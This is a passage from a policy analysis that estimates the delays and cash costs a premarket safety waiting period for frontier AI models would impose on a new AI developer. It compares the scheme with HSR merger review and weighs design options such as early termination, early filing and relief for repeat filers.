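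*FTC Issues Final Rule Overhauling and Increasing the Burden of HSR Filings*, written by lawyers for Business Law Today, calls the FTC's estimate of these hours too low and predicts that preparation will take two weeks or more. The standard had been five to ten business days after signing, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Tell Me More, Tell Me More*. ITIF, a think tank that wants a shorter form, also calls the FTC's estimate low in its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*. None of these critics gives its own estimate of the hours.

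The longer form lasted about a year. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated it on 12 February 2026 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the judge gave weight to the near-tripling of filing hours. The FTC appealed, but on 19 March the appeals court refused to keep the form in force during the appeal, so companies went back to the old one. They may still use the new form, and the FTC has said it may write another whatever happens on appeal. *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the agencies can still ask for the dropped material in voluntary access letters or second requests.

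The entrant in the example spends $61,000 in about two hours. An AI filing would cost more, because the developer has to run tests as well as collect documents. IFP's figures imply that each specialist costs $455,000 a year, so six of them working for two months would also cost $455,000, which is still less than the entrant spends in a day.

A new entrant may find it harder to hire the six specialists than to pay them. Large developers already employ such people and publish system cards. ICLE similarly complains that the 2025 merger form made first-time filers build a compliance system from scratch, while frequent filers spread the cost over many deals. The FTC partly agreed in its statement, saying it expected some of the new questions to cost a buyer less the second time. An entrant that didn't start preparing until its model was finished might lose two months before the waiting period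 even began.

### What a second request costs

The evidence on the cost of answering second requests is much worse. The FTC doesn't appear to publish any estimate. In its March 2026 request for comments, it asked companies what they spend and how much AI tools were reducing that cost.

The law firm Dechert found that significant US merger investigations lasted 12.3 months on average in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016, according to ACT | The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026). The App Association is a trade group campaigning for faster reviews, and Dechert has merger clients, so both have some interest in the subject. The average covers only "significant" investigations, which probably leaves out some of the easier ones. Companies also cause some of the delay, because they often take months to collect their documents.

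A long review can end a deal without anyone deciding that it is unlawful. Verisk, a data company, dropped its purchase of the software firm AccuLynx on 29 December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the deadline in the companies' contract. A long review can also delay a deal that the authority eventually clears. In November 2024 the British merger authority provisionally found that American Express Global Business Travel's purchase of a rival, CWT, would harm competition. The authority reversed that finding three months later and cleared the deal in March 2025, about nine months after opening its review.

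These cases show what a company has to be ready for when the law sets no end date for a review. They aren't a basis for predicting how long second-stage review of a model would take, because testers would spend most of that time working with the model, while merger staff wait for documents. A statute could also set a deadline, which the HSR Act does not do for the whole investigation.

### The average wait

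Take a rule with a fixed wait of 30 days and a 10% chance of a second stage lasting 90 more. The entrant's expected delay is

30 + (10% × 90) = 39 days

and its spending over that time is

$20 million × (39 ÷ 30) = $26 million

The $26 million that opponents of a waiting period could quote greatly overstates the loss. Most of the company's staff would keep working during the wait, and much of their work would be useful later. If $14 million of the monthly $20 million goes into the next model, the wait wastes at most the other $6 million a month, which pays for things like salespeople and rented servers with no customers to serve. Over 39 days, that comes to at most $7.8 million.

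The company can also file early. Just as merging companies can file before they have a final contract, a developer could file a nearly finished model, provided that it later showed how the final version differed. Suppose the entrant files 20 days before it would have been ready to launch anyway. The fixed wait then delays it by only 10 days, and a second stage by 100:

(90% × 10) + (10% × 100) = 19 days

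| What the calculation counts | Expected delay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| All spending during the wait | 39 days | $26 million |
| Only spending that the wait makes useless | 39 days | $7.8 million |
| The same, with filing 20 days early | 19 days | $3.8 million |

None of these figures includes lost sales, which depend on what rivals do in the meantime.

The assumed 10% chance of a second-stage review is also low for a new entrant. An office that tested nearly every new flagship model would send this one to second-stage review almost automatically, and it would know less about a new company than about one whose last four models it had tested. If the chance were 50%, the expected delay without early filing would be 75 days and the expected spending $50 million. If a second stage were certain, the delay would be 120 days and the spending $80 million.

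### Out of money on day 105

Under this rule, a company waits either 30 or 120 days, so one that is short of cash has to plan for 120 days rather than the 39-day average.

Suppose the entrant has $70 million in the bank on the day it files. If nothing goes wrong, it opens its service on day 30 with $50 million left. If the office begins a second stage, the money runs out on day 105, fifteen days before the wait ends. Work on the next model may be useful, but the company still has to pay for it, so the corrections in the table above don't make the money last longer. The company could make it last the full wait by cutting its spending by a sixth from day 30, but it would then open its service with no money left.

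A new entrant could look for new investors, but a second-stage review is a bad time to do so because investors can't easily tell whether the testers have found something alarming or were just busy for the first month. A written reason from the office would help, since the company could show it to investors.

Selling the company may not be quick either. A large enough purchase would need a merger filing and another 30-day wait. A rival could avoid that by licensing the entrant's technology and hiring its staff, as Nvidia did with Groq. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, from a technology trade group, defends such deals as a "soft landing" for start-ups that can't grow on their own. That may well be better for the staff than bankruptcy. But if the entrant ran short of money because of the safety rule's waiting period, the rule would have caused a new competitor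 to lose its team to an incumbent.

The longest possible wait therefore matters more to an entrant than the average wait. The next table shows how much cash an entrant spending $20 million a month would need to get through waits of different lengths.

| Wait | Length | Cash needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | 21 days | $14 million |
| The House bill, with its extension | 60 days | $40 million |
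| The example, with a second stage | 120 days | $80 million |
| Average significant merger investigation in 2025 | 12.3 months | $246 million |

The first three rows assume that nobody pauses the waiting period. In chemical regulation, companies agreed to a pause in almost every review that ran late. A new entrant would find it hard to refuse one, because the office could object to its model instead, and it would need enough cash to cover the extra days.

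### Showing the model to the government

An entrant may depend on a few ideas about training that its rivals don't have. A reviewer who needs full access to the model, its reasoning and its engineers would probably learn some of those ideas, and under Warner's bill the NSA would also have the model's weights.

The risk of a leak is hard to price. If a leak would take $1 billion off the company's value, even a 0.5% chance of one is an expected loss of $5 million, more than the $3.8 million in the last row of the delay calculation. A large developer has more secrets to lose, but it would be more likely to survive a leak because it has customers and computing capacity that a thief can't copy.

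Merger filings are confidential, but they can reach other parts of the government. ITIF notes that companies must also send their filings to the Department of War if the deal involves certain technologies, including applied AI. The FTC has asked what it would mean for companies to waive confidentiality so that the agencies could discuss a deal with that department. Each new recipient may have a good reason to see the filing, but also adds to the company's risk of a leak.

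A statute could reduce the risk by letting testers use the model on the developer's own servers whenever a test doesn't need a classified facility. It could also require the office to record who sees the filing and bar those people from working for a competing developer for a year. Outside evaluators would need the same restriction, since they may be testing a rival's model the following month.

### Seven weeks at the top

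Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, models that reach the top of the index stay there for a median of about seven weeks, and the best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year.

At that rate, the frontier moves about 1.2 points in 30 days and nearly 5 points in 120. If rivals didn't have to wait, a 30-day wait would use up about 60% of the median time at the top. A 120-day wait is more than twice that median, so a model that was the best in the world when finished would probably be worse than at least one other by the time it went on sale.

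A fixed waiting period does far less harm to an entrant when its rivals have to wait too, as they normally would. Suppose the entrant finishes its model on 1 March and a large developer finishes a slightly better one on 15 March. With no rule, the entrant has the best model on the market for two weeks. With a 30-day wait for both, the entrant launches on 31 March and its rival on 14 April, so the entrant still has the best model for two weeks. Customers are worse off, though, because they get both models a month later.

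If only the entrant goes through a second stage, the order of release changes. The entrant's model goes on sale on 29 June, when the rival's has been out for 76 days and may itself have been overtaken. A fixed wait would also put the entrant behind foreign developers that the rule didn't cover.

Even an identical wait is harder on a company with nothing else to sell. If the large developer earns $500 million a month from its existing model and the new one would add 10%, a month's wait costs it $50 million in sales. That is more than the entrant spends in a month, but the large developer still takes in $500 million while the entrant takes in nothing. Meanwhile, customers choosing a supplier for the year can sign with the large developer but not with the entrant.

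The index is a rough guide to what an entrant loses by waiting, because many customers don't need the model with the highest score. A company whose model is a few points behind but much cheaper may lose very little by launching a month later. The wait matters more to an entrant whose whole pitch to investors is that it is ahead.

### Do waiting periods keep new companies out?

Nobody seems to have measured how much a short, fixed waiting period reduces entry into a market. ICLE argues that filing costs stop some useful mergers, particularly small ones by companies that seldom file, and that the agencies never see the deals that nobody proposes. ICLE is right that the evidence leaves out those deals, but the direct cost of filing is small. For the smallest deal that needs a filing, the fee plus the cost of preparing both sides' forms, using the FTC's higher estimate, comes to about $157,000,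 or roughly 0.1% of the price. Delay and the fear of a lawsuit are more likely to deter companies.

Wollmann's study of the 2001 merger notification threshold is the strongest evidence that notification rules change behaviour. But it measured mergers between competitors, and a rule that discourages those mergers may leave more room for new companies.

The App Association says that acquisitions make up over 90% of start-up exits, when investors get their money back, so slow merger reviews discourage people from funding start-ups at all. The mechanism is plausible, but the association's paper supports it mostly with individual cases, and some are weak. For example, it lists a failed clinical trial among the troubles of GRAIL, a cancer-testing company, after regulators made Illumina give it up, but a slow review could hardly have caused the trial to fail.

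Chemical regulation is a closer parallel because the company has to wait before it can make a new product. Companies filed far fewer notices of new chemicals after Congress changed the default outcome, but the counts don't separate new companies from established ones. The drop is a reason to worry about a waiting period whose deadlines slip, but it is little evidence about one that reliably ends on day 30.

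The merger evidence is also a poor guide to how waiting would affect a company with no product. AccuLynx could keep selling its software while the FTC reviewed the company's sale. A developer waiting to launch its first model has nothing to sell in the meantime, so a delay of the same length would do it more damage.

### Ways to make the wait cheaper

Most start-ups would never file because they build on other companies' models. The App Association itself puts the cost of the main training run at $4 million to more than $100 million, which suggests that many developers who do train a model spend well below the top of that range. High thresholds have the same effect in merger law, where fewer than 0.02% of small American businesses and organizations file in any year, by the FTC's count. The company in the example, at $240 million a year, would probably fall outside Anthropic's proposed thresholds,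 which depend on revenue and research spending as well as compute, but a rule based on compute alone would cover it.

A fixed deadline is very useful to companies that do have to file. An investor who knows that the wait ends on day 30, or on day 60 at worst, can work out how much money the company needs. Nobody could have calculated this during the Fable 5 shutdown, which had no announced end. Much of the App Association's complaint is about uncertainty, and it praises a British tribunal for holding the merger authority to strict deadlines. Its evidence is therefore stronger against open-ended reviews than against a short wait with a fixed deadline.

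If early termination let half of all filings end on day 15, while 40% ran to day 30 and 10% went to a second stage, the expected delay would fall from 39 days to 31.5, and spending would fall by $5 million. The App Association says the merger agencies used to grant early termination in about 75% of cases. The official figure for fiscal 2019 is about 53% of all reported deals, but the 75% may cover only companies that asked for early termination. Early termination would not help a company that waits 120 days, and the merger agencies stopped granting it when filings surged.

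The FTC brought back early termination when it introduced the longer form, as Hughes Hubbard noted at the time. A similar trade could be good for an AI developer if answering extra questions shortens its wait. For an entrant spending $20 million a month with no income, ending the wait 15 days sooner saves $10 million, while 68 more hours of paperwork at the FTC's hourly rate cost less than it spends in an hour and a half.

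A statute should also let a developer fix its model during the review without restarting the waiting period. In merger review, CCIA objects to making companies file again when they offer a late remedy, because a new waiting period would punish them for offering it and might push them to defend the original deal in court instead. Similarly, a developer that finds a hole in its safeguards on day 25 might keep quiet about it if a repair added another month. ICLE suggests giving merger staff a defined extra period in exchange for documents about the change. An AI office could take, say, seven days to test a repair and leave the rest of the schedule unchanged.

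### Would relief for repeat filers favor incumbents?

A developer's second filing should take less work than its first, for both the developer and the office, so the office might shorten the wait for later filings. Whether that hurts entrants depends on whether the office grants the shorter wait based on the model or the company.

| Rule | Incumbent's new flagship | Incumbent's update | Entrant's first model |
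|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Shorter wait for updates to a reviewed model | 30 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Shorter wait for companies with a good record | 10 days | 10 days | 30 days |

An incumbent that files for one new flagship and four updates in a year spends 80 fewer days waiting under the second rule than it would with no relief. The entrant saves nothing until it has a model to update, so incumbents get most of the benefit. But they don't get a head start with a new flagship, and the entrant gets the same ten-day wait as soon as it updates its own model. The office would have to stop developers from passing off a new flagship as an update, probably by looking at how much more the model can do.

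The third rule is much worse for competition. An incumbent that finished its flagship on the same day as the entrant would launch 20 days earlier, a lead equal to about 40% of the median time at the top of Epoch's index. Even a careful new company would have to go through the longer wait before it could build a good record. A good record is also weak evidence about a new model with abilities that its predecessor lacked.

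ICLE would give the relief to first-time filers instead, through exemptions or more time to comply. That makes sense for a small merger in a market with many competitors, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a company with forty employees builds it. An AI statute could require the same depth of testing from entrants and help them with everything else. The office could assign staff to a first-time filer months before its model was ready, lend it standard tests, and check a draft of the filing so that a missing page didn't delay the start of the waiting period.

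The office could also test entrants first when it had too few testing teams. An entrant would be any company whose corporate group had no frontier model on sale, so a large developer couldn't get priority by filing through a new subsidiary. The delay would then fall on incumbents, which could keep selling their existing models while they waited for a team.
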